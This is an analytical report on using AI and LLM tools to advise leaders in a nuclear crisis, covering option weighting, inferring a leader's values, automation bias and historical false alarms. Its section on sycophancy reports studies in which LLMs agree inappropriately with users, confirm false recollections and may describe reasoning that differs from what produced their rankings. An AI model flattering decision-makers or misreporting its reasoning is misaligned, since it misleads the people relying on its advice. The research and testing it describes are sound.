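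The best answer to the objection may be the Board's 1990 proposal. For the most important questions, the Board wanted estimates to describe each major interpretation in full and give it one weight for the chance that it is correct and another for the risk of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose staff think there is a 90% chance that an adversary's alarm is propaganda and a 10% chance that it is real. On some agreed scale, scaling back a planned exercise does 2 units of harm, and holding the full exercise when the alarm is real does 100. The full exercise then has an expected harm of 10, so scaling it back is better even though the alarm is probably propaganda. This holds as long as the chance that the alarm is real is above 2%.

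The same calculation is dangerous if the precaution is an attack. A small chance of an enormous loss can seem to justify striking first, which was roughly the logic of Soviet pre-emption. But a first strike would start the war it was meant to avoid. Staff should use the method for steps they can reverse, and include the adversary's likely reaction when estimating the harm from each step.

An LLM could draft the competing interpretations, preferably at equal length and with a list of observations that would count against each. People should decide how much weight each interpretation deserves. To check whether the drafts contain any insight, testers can take two sets of old intelligence reports, one from a state that was afraid and one from a state that was preparing to attack. They can then remove the names and dates and ask the tool which interpretation fits each set better. Lesser-known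 cases are best, since a model might identify a famous crisis even without the names. If the tool rates fear as equally plausible for both sets, staff can still use it as a reminder to consider fear, but they should not count its answer as evidence.

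## Inferring what the leader being advised wants

Unlike an adversary, a leader has little reason to mislead the people drafting the options and can usually answer a question. But if nobody asks, software that ranks or shortlists options has to assume what the leader values, because one option is rarely the best in every respect.

In the invented case, the president wants to respond to a nuclear explosion at sea without starting a general war. Suppose three options remain: a wide strike on all the adversary's forward air bases, a single strike on the airfield the weapon came from, or a public warning with no strike. Staff score each option from 0 to 1 on military effect and on restraint. A program then gives the two criteria weights that sum to 1 and adds up each option's weighted scores.

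| Option | Military effect | Restraint | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide strike | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.60 | **0.66** |
| Single strike | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | **0.65** | 0.64 |
| Warning | 0.2 | 0.95 | **0.73** | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The recommendation changes from the warning to the single strike when the weight on military effect reaches about 0.38, and to the wide strike at about 0.57. The facts about the adversary and the weapons stay the same throughout. An LLM asked for "the best option" also has to trade one quality against the other, but it does so without a weight that anyone can inspect.

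Military planners have long known about this problem. The 2016 edition of the U.S. Army field manual FM 6-0 described a similar scoring table and warned that staff often change their minds about the weights while comparing options, which can change the preferred option. It said that comparing the options on each criterion was probably more useful than comparing totals. The Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced that chapter, but the warning applies to any weighted score.

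Adding up weighted scores can also rank a compromise too low. If the single strike scored 0.55 on restraint instead of 0.7, it would not rank first under any weighting, although a president might well prefer it to either extreme. And "nothing that starts a general war" is a limit, so an option that breaks it should be dropped however well it scores on military effect.

A program could learn the leader's values from stated guidance, answers to direct questions, past decisions and exercises, or the conversation itself. Guidance has the most authority but is usually short. A new president has made no nuclear decisions, and may choose differently in an exercise than in a real crisis. Conversation provides the most material and is the easiest to misread. A president who asks "How soon could we hit the airfield?" may be keen to strike, or may want to know how long it is safe to wait.

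### How staffs learn what a commander wants

Armies rely mainly on stated guidance. A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is for and what the result should look like, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits events. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) reviews research on what these statements contain. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 statements from US Army exercises and identified seven parts: the purpose of the mission, the objective, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, key decisions, constraints, and "anti-goals" (outcomes to avoid).

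Only eight of the 35 statements included the higher purpose, and anti-goals appeared least often. Australian officers also rated anti-goals the least important part. In a nuclear crisis, anti-goals could be the most important part, since half of the president's instruction in the invented case is an anti-goal. A form for recording presidential guidance should therefore have a separate space for them.

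Staffs then check that they have understood. In a confirmation brief, given as soon as they receive an order, subordinates tell the commander what they take it to mean. In a backbrief, given once they have had time to plan, they explain how they intend to carry it out. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* explains that the confirmation brief lets a commander find gaps in the plan and discrepancies between the commander's plan and subordinates' plans.

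Staff can check their understanding of the president's guidance by saying which actions they think it allows, for example, "We would treat a strike on the airfield as within your guidance and a strike on air defences near the capital as outside it. Is that right?" This lets the president spot a mistake, whereas repeating the president's words back shows only that staff heard them. An LLM could quickly draft such restatements for an adviser to read out, including some that deliberately test actions close to the limit of the guidance.

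Even trained officers often misjudge what their commander wants. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army researcher, gave company commanders orders from their battalion commanders and then told them the situation had changed. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. Shattuck discounted six of those, three because the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander had proposed, which left 11 of the 32, or 34%. The officers had worked together for between a week and 21 months, and those who had worked together longer did not seem to do better.

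Stewart objects that Shattuck tested whether subordinates chose the same solution as their commander, when a statement of intent may only set boundaries. Some responses that Shattuck counted as failures could have been within those boundaries. Still, Shattuck's method would make a good test of an advisory tool. Testers could describe an unexpected development to the leader and the tool separately, then ask the leader which of the tool's suggestions are acceptable, including ones the leader would not have chosen. COA-GPT's developers say its plans follow a commander's intent, but its simulated battles did not include a test like this.

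### Why past choices don't reveal values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer sets a reward, such as points for winning, and a program finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and estimates the reward they are pursuing. Each choice the person makes between two options narrows the range of possible rewards.

Suppose that in an exercise the president chose an option that scored 0.55 higher than its rival on military effect and 0.45 lower on restraint. If a fixed weight explains that choice, the weight on military effect must be at least 0.45. In another exercise, the president rejected an option that scored 0.35 higher on military effect and 0.65 lower on restraint, so the weight can't be above 0.65. The two choices are consistent with either recommendation, because in the earlier table the single strike scores higher for weights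 from 0.45 to 0.57 and the wide strike scores higher from 0.57 to 0.65. A program that used the midpoint, 0.55, would rank the single strike first without showing how close the scores were (0.645 to 0.630).

More exercises could narrow that range, but only if the president's choices reflect the president's values. Designers commonly allow for mistakes by assuming that people usually choose the better option and occasionally err at random. But people also repeat mistakes, and a program built on that assumption will treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

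*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone can't reveal their goals. It treats behaviour as the result of two hidden things, the person's goals and a "planner", which is the procedure that turns goals into actions, with all its biases and errors. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals. If a president holds fire in every exercise, the record is equally consistent with wanting to hold fire and making no mistakes, wanting to fire and getting it wrong every time, or having no relevant goals and acting from habit. More observation can't settle which is true, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

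Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Crude explanations such as "whatever they did was what they wanted" are among the shortest, and a realistic account of human goals and biases is longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner in an explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. This part of the argument is less formal because program length depends on the programming language.

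People do understand one another's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as irrational, and conclude that designers have to build such assumptions into a program because behaviour alone can't supply them. Sometimes that is easy, because everyone would agree on the assumption, such as that the order in which options are listed shouldn't matter. If a president chose the top option in four exercises and it was always a strike, staff can rerun the exercises with the order reversed. A president who still chooses the top option was probably influenced by the order (a framing effect).

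It is harder to interpret a president who prefers restraint until American troops die and then orders a large strike. The order could be a lapse caused by anger, or it could reflect a sincere view about what the deaths require. A program has to treat it as one or the other, so its designers should write down which they chose, and the president should be able to overrule that choice in peacetime.

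### In the Moment

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded the most relevant public attempt to match algorithms to the values of particular people. DARPA (2022) announced the programme, In the Moment, for difficult decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained that the usual ways of evaluating AI don't work without an agreed right answer. The programme therefore measures how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of a trusted person. DARPA (2023) chose Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms, and CACI International to run the evaluation.

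The work has concentrated on medical triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes scenarios in which each answer indicates a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness, risk aversion or "moral desert". The researchers chose the attributes from earlier studies and interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case with an injured thief and a less badly injured person who had tried to stop the theft. The unadjusted model chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were more severe. When the prompt set moral desert high, the model chose to treat the other person first.

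McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report tests with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The participants answered questions that measured four attributes, including how much they favoured patients from their own unit and how far they put their own safety first. They then saw decisions from an AI set to match their answers, an AI set to differ from them, and an unadjusted AI. Participants tended to trust an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either the matched AI or the unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Both results can hold because people who must choose between two AIs can consistently pick the one they trust more, even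 if they trust it only slightly more.

The tests show that people would rather delegate to software that decides as they do, but not that its decisions are better. A medic with a bad habit, for example, might prefer an AI that shares it. The results come from undated slides, and two of the eight researchers listed work for Kitware, which builds the algorithms.

The method would also be hard to transfer to a president. Medics make triage decisions repeatedly and can answer questions about many realistic scenarios, but nobody has established which attributes predict a leader's choices in a nuclear crisis. The completed profile would be extremely sensitive, because an adversary who stole it could learn which threats the president was likely to give in to.

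According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and aims to let people delegate high-stakes decisions to AI without staying involved. That is the wrong aim for nuclear advice. A better one is helping decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action, which McVay and colleagues list as a possibility for future research.

### When the adviser learns what its user wants to hear

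An LLM that knows a leader's leanings can use them to rank options, but it can also use them to tell the leader what he or she appears to want to hear. This tendency is called sycophancy, and recent measurements suggest that giving an LLM personal information about the user often makes it worse.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model accepts a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite such agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause seems to be the profile's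 match with the user rather than the extra text.

The profile raised inappropriate agreement about as much in high-stakes cases (6.99 points) as in medium-stakes ones (6.94). The user's manner mattered more than the stakes. Without a profile, the models inappropriately agreed 34% of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% for those who seemed open to it. A president who is short with advisers in a crisis could therefore get worse advice from a program. The users in this research were synthetic, and none was a head of government, so the percentages don't predict how often a program would inappropriately agree with a president.

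Real conversations produce a similar but less uniform pattern. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 American students and used it to generate new personal advice from five models. A memory profile drawn from the chats was associated with an increase in overly agreeable advice of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so a buyer may be able to find a model without this problem.

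Jain and colleagues also had participants rate explanations of political topics from two of the models. The explanations reflected a participant's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views accurately. This is a problem for anyone building an adviser, because a model that infers the leader's views better could also mirror them more.

The tool may also accept a false account of what the leader has already said. *OP-Bench* (2026) uses the term "memory-level sycophancy" for a model confirming a user's false recollection of something that isn't in its records. In a crisis, an aide might tell the tool, "The president has already ruled out waiting", and the tool might agree even though the president never said so. Testers can give the tool false statements like this and count how often it accepts them.

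Training can add to the problem if it rewards the wrong qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model using another LLM as the grader. Grading instructions that rewarded "responsiveness" or "user compliance" produced 3.7 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that rewarded the opposite. For "supportiveness" the gap was 6 points. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, so these gaps are probably larger than usual. But "responsive to the commander" would look reasonable in a military specification, so a buyer should read the grading instructions used in training.

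The leader's values should affect the order of the options but never the estimates. If the estimated chance of nuclear retaliation is 40%, a president eager to strike should see the same figure as a reluctant one. Designers can enforce this by giving the leader's profile only to the program that ranks the options, not to those that produce estimates and summaries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest that systems might exclude profiles when a task calls for factual correction. To check this, testers can run the same file with a hawkish profile, a cautious one and none. The ranking may change, but the casualty figures, probabilities and caveats should not.

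A program that keeps learning can also influence the choices it learns from. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.55 and ranks the single strike first. The president asks several questions about the other air bases, so the program raises the weight to 0.58, which moves the wide strike into first place. The president then chooses the wide strike, partly because it is ranked first, and the program counts this as confirmation that the weight is above 0.57. A tool should therefore not learn from choices that followed its own recommendation.

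### Asking, displaying and showing what would change the ranking

Staff can most directly settle the range from 0.45 to 0.65 by asking the president whether gaining 0.3 on military effect is worth giving up 0.4 on restraint. But that is the same as asking the president to choose between the two strikes. The inference only ruled out the warning, and an option without a strike should stay on the page anyway. So when the list is short, inference saves the president almost no work.

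It could save more when a program has to cut 300 drafts to a handful. Even then, the program should keep every option that ranks first under at least one plausible set of weights, not just the one that ranks first at the midpoint of the range. The answer to a question may depend on its wording, so staff can ask important questions in two forms in peacetime and go back to the president if the answers conflict.

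Displaying the assumed values lets the president correct them, if they appear in a form the president can judge. A president can reject a statement such as "This ranking assumes you would not risk attacks on our own bases to destroy the other air bases" more easily than "Military effect: 0.55", which means very little to most people. A hurried reader may still accept whatever is displayed, as people do with other defaults. If the tool is an LLM, its description of the values it used may also not match what produced its ranking. A simple scoring formula is safer in this respect because staff can recalculate the result.

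Staff can show what would change the ranking without knowing anything about the leader. The page could state that the warning ranks first if military effect counts for less than about 38% of the decision, the single strike between 38% and 57%, and the wide strike above that, and explain what those shares would mean in practice. The same calculation shows where a small change in a score would change the recommendation. If staff lowered the single strike's restraint score from 0.70 to 0.65, the wide strike would take the lead at about 54%, and a program that assumed a weight of 55% would switch its recommendation from the single strike to the wide one. With six or seven criteria, there would be too many switching points to show, so staff would have to pick the few closest to the assumed weights.

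No published trial seems to have tested these remedies against each other with officials as participants. Researchers could run one in an exercise by giving similar groups tools that each use a different remedy, then asking participants a week later, without time pressure, which option best matched what they had wanted. Until there are results, asking the president is the best choice when a crisis lasts days, with the switching points as a check on the answers. When there are only minutes, the program should list the options in a fixed order that staff agreed beforehand, without ranking them, and let the president weigh them.

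## How people rely on machine advice under pressure

A tool can be wrong even if it lists options fairly and keeps the leader's wishes out of its estimates. The outcome then depends on whether anybody notices. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people catch a machine's errors, mostly with students, pilots and doctors, and more recently with future army officers.

The main problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to treat its omissions as evidence that nothing is happening, when other evidence should prevail. Suppose a tool condenses forty intelligence reports on the adversary's air bases. Its summary includes a claim that crews at one base have loaded nuclear bombs, but the cited report describes a drill with dummy bombs. An adviser who repeats the claim to the president without opening the report makes an error of commission, or acting on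 wrong advice. The summary also leaves out a report of fuel convoys heading for a second base. An adviser who assumes that base is quiet because the summary doesn't mention it makes an error of omission.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice from a machine in favour of their own judgement, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. For example, a tool might correctly identify an adversary's exercise as a drill held every October, and an adviser might dismiss this because it came from a computer. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* puts automation bias first among the dangers of military teams of people and machines, but some of the experiments suggest that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. Correcting one mistake can also make the other worse.

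### The same task with and without an aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published what Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an aid that announced these events and named the button. The researchers told this half that the gauges and map were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't.

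Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

These students did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They also gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for the students without it. A buyer who looked only at the average would approve the aid without learning what happened when it failed. A trial of an advisory tool should therefore report separate results for cases where the tool was wrong and cases where it gave no alert.

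Professional pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator. When the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning, nearly all of them shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire, and in a questionnaire afterwards the pilots agreed that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one.

### What drives each fault

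Workload is part of the explanation, since checking takes attention that people need for other tasks. The students had to keep working the joystick, and the aid seemed to make glancing at the four gauges unnecessary. Advisers in a crisis would also have other demands on their attention, including phone calls, meetings and a president's questions.

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that urgent settings can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in military command, where constraints keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable. Her paper discusses evidence from aviation and similar fields, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect in a nuclear crisis than to its size.

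In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) say AI could raise nuclear risk in several ways, including shorter decision times, trust in AI, unskilled use and the loss of skills that people no longer practise. But they also think AI could give leaders more time. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a state is that its weapons would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

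People watch a machine less closely when it has a good record. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for nuclear advice because a tool would build its record in peacetime, when "nothing unusual" is nearly always the right answer. By the time a crisis came, its users could have gone years without needing to check its advice.

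Sharing a task with a machine also weakens people's sense of responsibility for it. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and to follow more of its wrong instructions (a stronger correlation). Aviation Today compares this to the way people clap less loudly in a group. Similarly, each official on a nuclear conference call may assume that another has read the underlying reports.

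Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice, but not much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least and most experienced readers both got around 80% of cases right when the suggestions were correct, but when the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got only about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

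People reject good advice for somewhat different reasons. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Self-confidence also matters, as a large experiment on military identification shows.

### Identifying aircraft under time pressure

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023 preprint, published in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden picture of an aircraft and had to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. In most of these rounds, a teammate described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion,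 and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the opinion was right.

With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, where a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. That is plausible, but the measure counts changes from wrong to right as well as right to wrong, so a lower rate is not necessarily better.

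As expected, less confident participants changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Heads of government are presumably more confident than most people, but few have any practice at judging nuclear warnings. The experiment doesn't show whether their confidence or their inexperience would matter more.

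Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds in which AI advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

| Outcome, as a share of all those rounds | Cadets | Public |
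|---|---|---|
| Changed to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These shares combine rounds with right and wrong advice, which makes both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice look rarer than they were. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to a statistical model. When it was right, both groups must have rejected it well over 45% of the time. Some participants may have done so because they were sure of their first answer, rather than because they distrusted the algorithm.

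Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain why cadets followed bad advice less often than the public, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years later, after chatbots had become familiar, and got 77% right in practice, compared with the public's 52%. They still followed bad advice less often after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but they were no more willing than the public to accept good advice.

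The cadets also changed their answer more often when they were told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" (8.5% of the time) than when they were told that testing was still under way (4.6%). It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues regard the higher rate as sensible trust in tested systems. In this experiment, though, the description of the testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. An official who tells a president that a tool is "fully tested" is likely to increase the president's reliance on it, even if the tests did not resemble a nuclear crisis.

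Neither experiment could test omission errors, because the adviser always gave an opinion except in control rounds, when participants couldn't revise their answers. This gap matters for tools that summarise, because most of the failures researchers found when they graded LLMs' military briefs were omissions.

### Whether people and machines do better together

Officials often assume that a person and a machine will each catch the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

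Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Results varied widely, and much depended on which was better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

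Nobody knows whether a human adviser or a tool would better judge an adversary's intentions in a nuclear crisis, because there are too few cases to score either. The pooled results therefore don't show whether human review would correct the tool's advice or make it worse. The comparison between people with an aid and people alone is more useful here, since a person will make the decision anyway. In that comparison, people did better with an aid.

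The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse when people chose from a fixed set of answers (−0.27). They seemed to do better when people produced open-ended work such as text or images (0.19), although that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the pattern holds for military staff, it is a modest reason to prefer tools that help draft options over tools that recommend one.

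### Advice in fluent prose

In the aircraft experiments, the adviser gave a one-line opinion, whereas an LLM can give reasons, answer objections and revise its answer in conversation. Probasco and colleagues worry that this encourages military users to treat the program as a human companion and ask it to do things nobody has tested it for.

In a medical experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six diagnostic cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Half received LLM advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the rest received advice without those errors. Doctors given the flawed advice averaged about 73% accuracy, compared with 85% for the others, so the course evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice.

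Doctors can also make too little use of an LLM. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses. These doctors scored 76%, and those using ordinary references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so many of the doctors who had access apparently didn't use the better answers available to them.

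Doctors see patients every day and often learn later whether they were right. An adviser judging whether a government is about to use nuclear weapons has had no such feedback, which could make either fault worse.

### False alarms and mistaken shootings

No study has tested leaders in a real nuclear crisis. The nearest evidence comes from a few incidents in which people, usually ranked well below a head of government, had to judge a machine's output quickly.

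On 9 November 1979, a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live displays as a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers compared the displays with data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and within minutes concluded that the alarm was false. By then, fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. The number of missiles on the displays kept changing, and different command posts saw different numbers.

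In both cases, people overruled the machine because they had separate evidence to check it against. But one of the two alarms apparently came close to reaching the president. In his memoirs, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes a night-time call telling Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was about a minute from phoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. Accounts differ on which alarm this was. The episode suggests that a senior adviser can fully believe a false warning and that a president may first hear of one from someone who believes it, though it isn't evidence of what Carter would have done.

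In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov dismissed a Soviet satellite warning that reported one missile and then four more, with the system's highest level of confidence. He thought the attack was implausibly small, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said that he had not been certain. The case shows that a person with technical knowledge and an independent reason for doubt can reject a machine's high-confidence warning, though the same scepticism would have been disastrous if the attack had been real. It is only one case, and it is weak evidence about leaders, because Petrov was a duty officer whose job was to assess the warning, and his superiors received it along with his doubts.

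During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They also blame an organisation that relied on the automated settings by default.

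The shootings resulted from procedures that favoured accepting the machine's output, as well as from the credulity of a few soldiers, and they show how quickly a wrong classification can lead to a lethal decision under such procedures. A president would have more advisers and, with luck, more time than a Patriot crew, but would depend on subordinates who might have only a minute to decide.

The best-known military case of people rejecting good advice occurred in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. The US Navy's investigation gives a narrower account, in which the system's records showed the aircraft climbing while crew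 members reported that it was descending towards the ship. In either account, more trust in the machine might have saved the passengers. Kahn and colleagues study Army and Navy air defence incidents alongside accidents involving Teslas and airliners, and look for remedies in training, design and procedures.

Only one publicly known warning has led a head of state to activate his nuclear briefcase. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Analysts disagree about whether anyone seriously considered retaliating. Relations with Washington were also fairly good, so the episode is weak evidence of how a leader who already expects an attack would react.

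### Explanations and training

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor stated confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, although designers often hope that explanations will help people spot bad advice. LLM explanations might do harm. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers even when the extra length did not improve their accuracy.

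An explanation is more likely to help if it points the reader to evidence outside the tool. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For the claim about loaded bombs, a link to the original report would help more than a paragraph explaining why the tool produced the claim.

Training works better if it describes the errors. Skitka's second experiment used the same simulator with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. A third group also learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically reliable.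 Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

None of the training reduced omission errors, probably because people have nothing to verify when the machine doesn't announce an event. Staff using a summarising tool would still have to check the source reports for anything the summary left out, though they could save time by reading only a few reports chosen at random.

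Evidence is mixed on whether telling people they will have to answer for their performance improves it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The same pilots were also likely to remember signs of trouble that had not been there. An adviser's sincere memory of checking a claim is therefore poor evidence that the check happened, so the tool should log which source documents each reviewer opened.

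### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who writes down a judgement before seeing the tool's answer can't simply adopt that answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 people, along with two other ways of making them think first, including a delay before the advice appeared. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants disliked the designs, so a president who could switch them off might do so.

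Asking people to make their own judgment before they see a machine's advice may mainly make them agree with it less, however good the advice is. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a provisional reading did not make them slower.

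Sean Everett and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders with an LLM and 70 clinicians. Average accuracy was 82% when the clinician gave an opinion first and 85% when the AI did, too small a gap to be statistically reliable. The AI alone scored about 90%, so clinicians had little bad advice to catch. The aircraft experiments can't settle which order works better either, because everyone in them answered before seeing the advice. That may be one reason participants rejected so much good advice.

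Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 50 are wrong. If a reviewer who makes a judgment before seeing the advice catches 60% of the errors, and one who sees the advice first catches 20%, the first reviewer will miss 20 errors and the second will miss 40.

If judging first also makes the reviewer reject 8% of the right advice instead of 2%, the reviewer will reject 76 of the 950 right pieces instead of 19. The reviewer would then follow wrong advice 20 fewer times but reject right advice 57 more times, so judging first is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting right advice. A rule that simply makes people more sceptical is therefore not always safe, because a nuclear war could start if people follow a false report of an incoming attack or reject a correct report that an apparent attack is a drill.

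Making a tool more accurate doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers, because they may check its advice less carefully. If engineers halve the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but reviewers relax and catch only 20% of errors instead of 60%, 2% of the advice is still wrong after review.

### A second analysis

Adding a second person helps less than one might expect. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Each pair shared a screen and an aid, and the second person also had arithmetic to do, so both could easily miss the same event. By contrast, the officers who overruled the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had data that did not pass through the faulty equipment.

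A second analysis therefore has to use different sources, or at least the original documents, and its author should not see the first conclusion until both analyses are finished. The table extends the invented case and assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch. Its last column gives the chance of at least one error when a decision depends on ten pieces of advice whose errors are independent.

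| Review | Advice still wrong | At least one error in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| One reviewer, sees the advice first | 4% | 34% |
| One reviewer, judges first | 2% | 18% |
| Two who judge first, with the second catching 20% of what the first missed | 1.6% | 15% |
| Two who judge first, fully independent | 0.8% | 8% |

The last two rows differ only in how independent the second reviewer is. Full independence is hard to achieve when every report relies on the same satellite photograph, which may well happen in a crisis.

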